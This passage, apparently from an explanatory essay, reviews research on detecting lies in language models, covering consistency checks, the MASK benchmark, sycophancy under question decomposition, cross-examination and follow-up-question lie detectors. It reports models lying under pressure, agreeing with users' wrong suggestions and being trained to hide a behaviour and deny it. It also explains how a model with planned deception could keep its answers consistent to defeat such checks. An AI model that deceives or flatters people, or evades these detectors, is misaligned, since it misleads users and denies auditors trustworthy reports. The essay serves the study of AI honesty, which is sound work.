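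Christiano and colleagues call their own argument far from watertight. A dishonest model might need so much computation to pass many checks that telling the truth would be easier, and they leave open whether such checks exist. They also look for the worst case, so the human simulator shows that a reporter can be consistent and misleading, not that ordinary training produces one.

### Why a contradiction is weak evidence of a lie

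When a model contradicts itself, the cause is usually a mistake. For example, a model might give 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies and 2,000 are honest mistakes. Even if a check for contradictions is better at catching lies than mistakes, most of the answers it flags could still be mistakes because mistakes are so much more common.

| Type of answer | Number | Routes disagree | Number of disagreements |
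|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7,900 | 8% | 632 |
| Honest mistake | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Lie | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,912 |

Disagreement raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 21% to 67%, so the check detects errors well, but it raises the chance that the answer is a lie only from 1% to 4%. Even if the routes disagreed on every lie, only about 5% of disagreements would involve a lie.

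The result reverses if the model is good at keeping its lies consistent. If the routes disagree on only 10% of lies, then 10 of 1,842 disagreements, or 0.5%, involve a lie. Disagreement is then evidence that the model is not lying, because honest mistakes cause contradictions more often than lies do.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, nevertheless used this kind of disagreement to look for deception in 16 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a shuffled list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. One link was missing, so the right answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap. They counted a model as deceptive when it got the long question wrong and the short one right, reasoning that easy questions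 are more likely to bring out what a speaker really believes.

A second score measured whether the model did better on complete chains than on broken ones, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign of a hidden aim. Both scores rose as the chains grew longer, up to 80 people, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score alone can establish deception, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence of it.

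An honest mistake could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model overlooks the gap in half of the long lists, never overlooks it in the short ones, and always recognises a complete chain. It would then contradict itself on half of the broken chains and be right twice as often on complete chains as on broken ones. Both scores would be high, even though the model only overlooked gaps in long lists.

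Another of their experiments supports this reading. They told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the models a reason to say yes. This pushed the second score towards yes but barely changed the rate of contradictions, which depended mainly on the length of the chain.

### Changing the incentive as well as the question

To separate lies from mistakes, a tester can ask a model the same question with and without giving it a reason to answer falsely. A model that doesn't know the answer should do badly both times. If it answers correctly only when it has no reason to lie, ignorance is a poor explanation for its false answer.

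The MASK benchmark applies this test to 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues first pressure the model to answer falsely, as in the press statement about the US poverty rate. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes/no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's other answers fit the belief. They compare the neutral answers with the answer given under pressure only if the neutral answers agree with each other.

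In MASK, agreement among the neutral answers shows that the model has a stable belief, and disagreement with the pressured answer shows that it departed from that belief. The benchmark can find lies without an answer key because a lie contradicts what the model believes, whether or not that belief is true.

Of the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (63% of the examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (27%). GPT-4o lied in 45%. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

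Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched their verdict of honest or lying in 84% of cases, which suggests that most of the contradictions weren't just confusion. But MASK doesn't measure intent separately. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement would mislead somebody. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), some of these merely tempt a model to lie, while others directly request misinformation, so some of the lies are closer to following instructions than to planning to deceive.

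Some models contradict themselves in this way without any pressure from a tester. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined models that avoid or misstate facts about censored topics. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15 out of 100 in ordinary chat to 77 when the prompt began with a few examples. Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27 to 51. The models evidently still had much of the knowledge that their ordinary answers left out.

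#### Removing a suggestion from the sub-questions

Decomposition can also remove an incentive, because a sub-question can leave out parts of the original prompt. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. Many models tend to agree with the user, which is called *sycophancy*.

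The table compares four ways of answering. The model saw worked examples in each case.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 79.7% | 63.1% | 16.6 |
| Reason step by step | 86.0% | 64.7% | 21.3 |
| Sub-questions in one session | 85.6% | 56.5% | 29.1 |
| Sub-questions in separate sessions | 81.8% | 72.6% | 9.2 |

Splitting the question within one session made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion, so the benefit came from using separate sessions. Separate sessions gave the best result of the four methods when there was a suggestion, but without one they were about four percentage points less accurate than step-by-step reasoning.

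The suggestion still had some influence, because the model saw it when writing the sub-questions and again when combining the sub-answers. A tester who wants to check for sycophancy could leave the suggestion out of both stages.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The model never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning, even when it followed the suggestion. The researchers also inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. The final answer changed in 10% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 29% when the model answered sub-questions in one session, and 34% when it answered them in separate sessions. Decomposition therefore made the final answer depend more on the steps, and comparing routes requires this dependence.

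The experiment used one model, which is now old, and measured accuracy rather than how often the direct and decomposed answers disagreed. It shows that answering sub-questions separately can avoid a bias in the prompt, but it doesn't show how reliably disagreement would identify sycophancy.

### Cross-examination by a second model

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model cross-examine another about a claim. The examiner asks the examinee several questions, asks follow-up questions based on the answers for up to five rounds, and then decides whether the claim is correct. In some tests the same model played both roles.

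ChatGPT generated about seven questions per claim, and in roughly three-quarters of its examinations it broke the claim into sub-questions. For a claim that Edmund is the second oldest of the four children in a C. S. Lewis novel, the questions covered their birth order, their ages and which child was second oldest. GPT-3 broke claims down in only about a tenth of its examinations and was usually worse at finding false claims.

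The next table shows ChatGPT's results when it examined its own claims three times and took the majority verdict. The last column shows the F1 of a method that rejects every claim, calculated from ChatGPT's error rate on each dataset.

| Dataset | Wrong claims caught by "Are you sure?" | Wrong claims caught by cross-examination | F1, cross-examination | F1, reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
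| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

These claims were ordinary answers to factual questions, so nearly all of the false ones were probably honest mistakes. The courtroom method detected errors well, but the results provide little evidence about lying.

Cohen and colleagues came closer to testing lying when they told models to produce plausible false claims. The ChatGPT examiner rejected between 87% and 99% of these claims. An examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%, because this set contained no true claims. The test was also easy because the instruction to answer falsely apparently applied only to the original claim, which left the examinee free to contradict it with correct answers.

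In a sample of 96 cross-examinations, when the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee's other answers were also wrong about 80% of the time. For example, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and answered eight again when asked how many vertices an octahedron has. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned a set of false facts that support each other.

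### Follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided the problem that a lying model can keep its story consistent by asking questions unrelated to the claim. After a suspect answer, they asked 48 fixed yes/no questions, each in its own copy of the conversation. Some were about lying, some were simple factual questions such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. A simple classifier, trained on 1,792 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, then used the replies to estimate whether the model had lied.

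A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under a normal prompt. The detector separated lies from honest answers well in some settings and badly in others.

| How the researchers produced the lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Instructions to lie, on topics absent from the detector's training | above 0.99 |
| Training GPT-3 to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson with a quota | 0.76 |
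| A user's suggestion of a wrong answer | 0.42 |

The detector did slightly worse than guessing on sycophantic answers, but a version that used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies scored 0.74.

This method can distinguish a lie from a mistake, unlike a comparison of routes. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie again, so it seems to detect whether the model is disposed to give false answers. But the signal may not be specific to lying. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) found that a model's responses to follow-up questions, and even to unrelated text, help predict how well it performs.

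#### Tests on newer models

Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested the same kind of detector on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, retraining it for each one. When prompts told the models to lie, the detector worked better on more capable models. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it accepts, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

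They then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. The detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.50 on these models, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies. Two detectors that read internal states also did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The unrelated questions also failed on models without this training that were prompted to hide the same kind of secret, so training wasn't the only cause.

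A judge model that read the suspects' written reasoning reached 0.82. This figure favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They needed such evidence because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief either way. This makes lie detectors hard to test, since researchers must establish what a model believes before they can show that its statement is a lie, and establishing that is already a form of lie detection.

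One of their tests for belief resembles a decomposition check. They trained a model to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", the model wrote *je suis allée*, the feminine form. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The user can see that the translation contradicts the denial without reading the model's reasoning. In new situations, the versions based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, although in some cases only the reasoning showed it.

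### What the check would show in four cases

Mistakes, sycophancy, instructed lies and planned deception can all make a direct answer false. The table shows what a tester would probably see after splitting the question and asking each part in a separate session.

| Cause of the false answer | Answers to the sub-questions | Effect of removing the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | right, or wrong for the same reason | none, because there was no incentive |
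| Sycophancy | mostly unaffected if they leave out the user's opinion | the direct answer usually becomes correct |
| Instructed lie | true if the instruction is absent, possibly false if it is present | the direct answer usually becomes correct |
| Planned deception | false wherever the model sees a connection to its aim | unknown, because the tester may not know the aim |

The check is most promising for sycophancy, since users can see their own opinions in the prompt and remove them. An instructed lie is harder for an outsider to expose. If a company tells its customer-service model to hide a product's defects, the instruction is present in every session a customer opens, so the check can help the customer only if some sub-question falls outside the instruction. The company or an auditor can delete the instruction and compare the answers.

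The assumptions behind separate questioning are least likely to hold when a model plans its deception. A model that pursues the same aim in every session has a reason to watch for related questions, and it can work out in each session which answers serve that aim. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that models often maintain a false answer when questioned about it. Training a model to give consistent answers could make its false answers more consistent as well as its true ones.

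There is also very little evidence about this case. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no real examples of highly capable models with hidden aims of their own. The models they trained as substitutes were not trained to evade the detectors. They think lie detectors may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit. But some safety arguments would need at least 95% certainty in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", and they conclude that current detectors can't support such claims.
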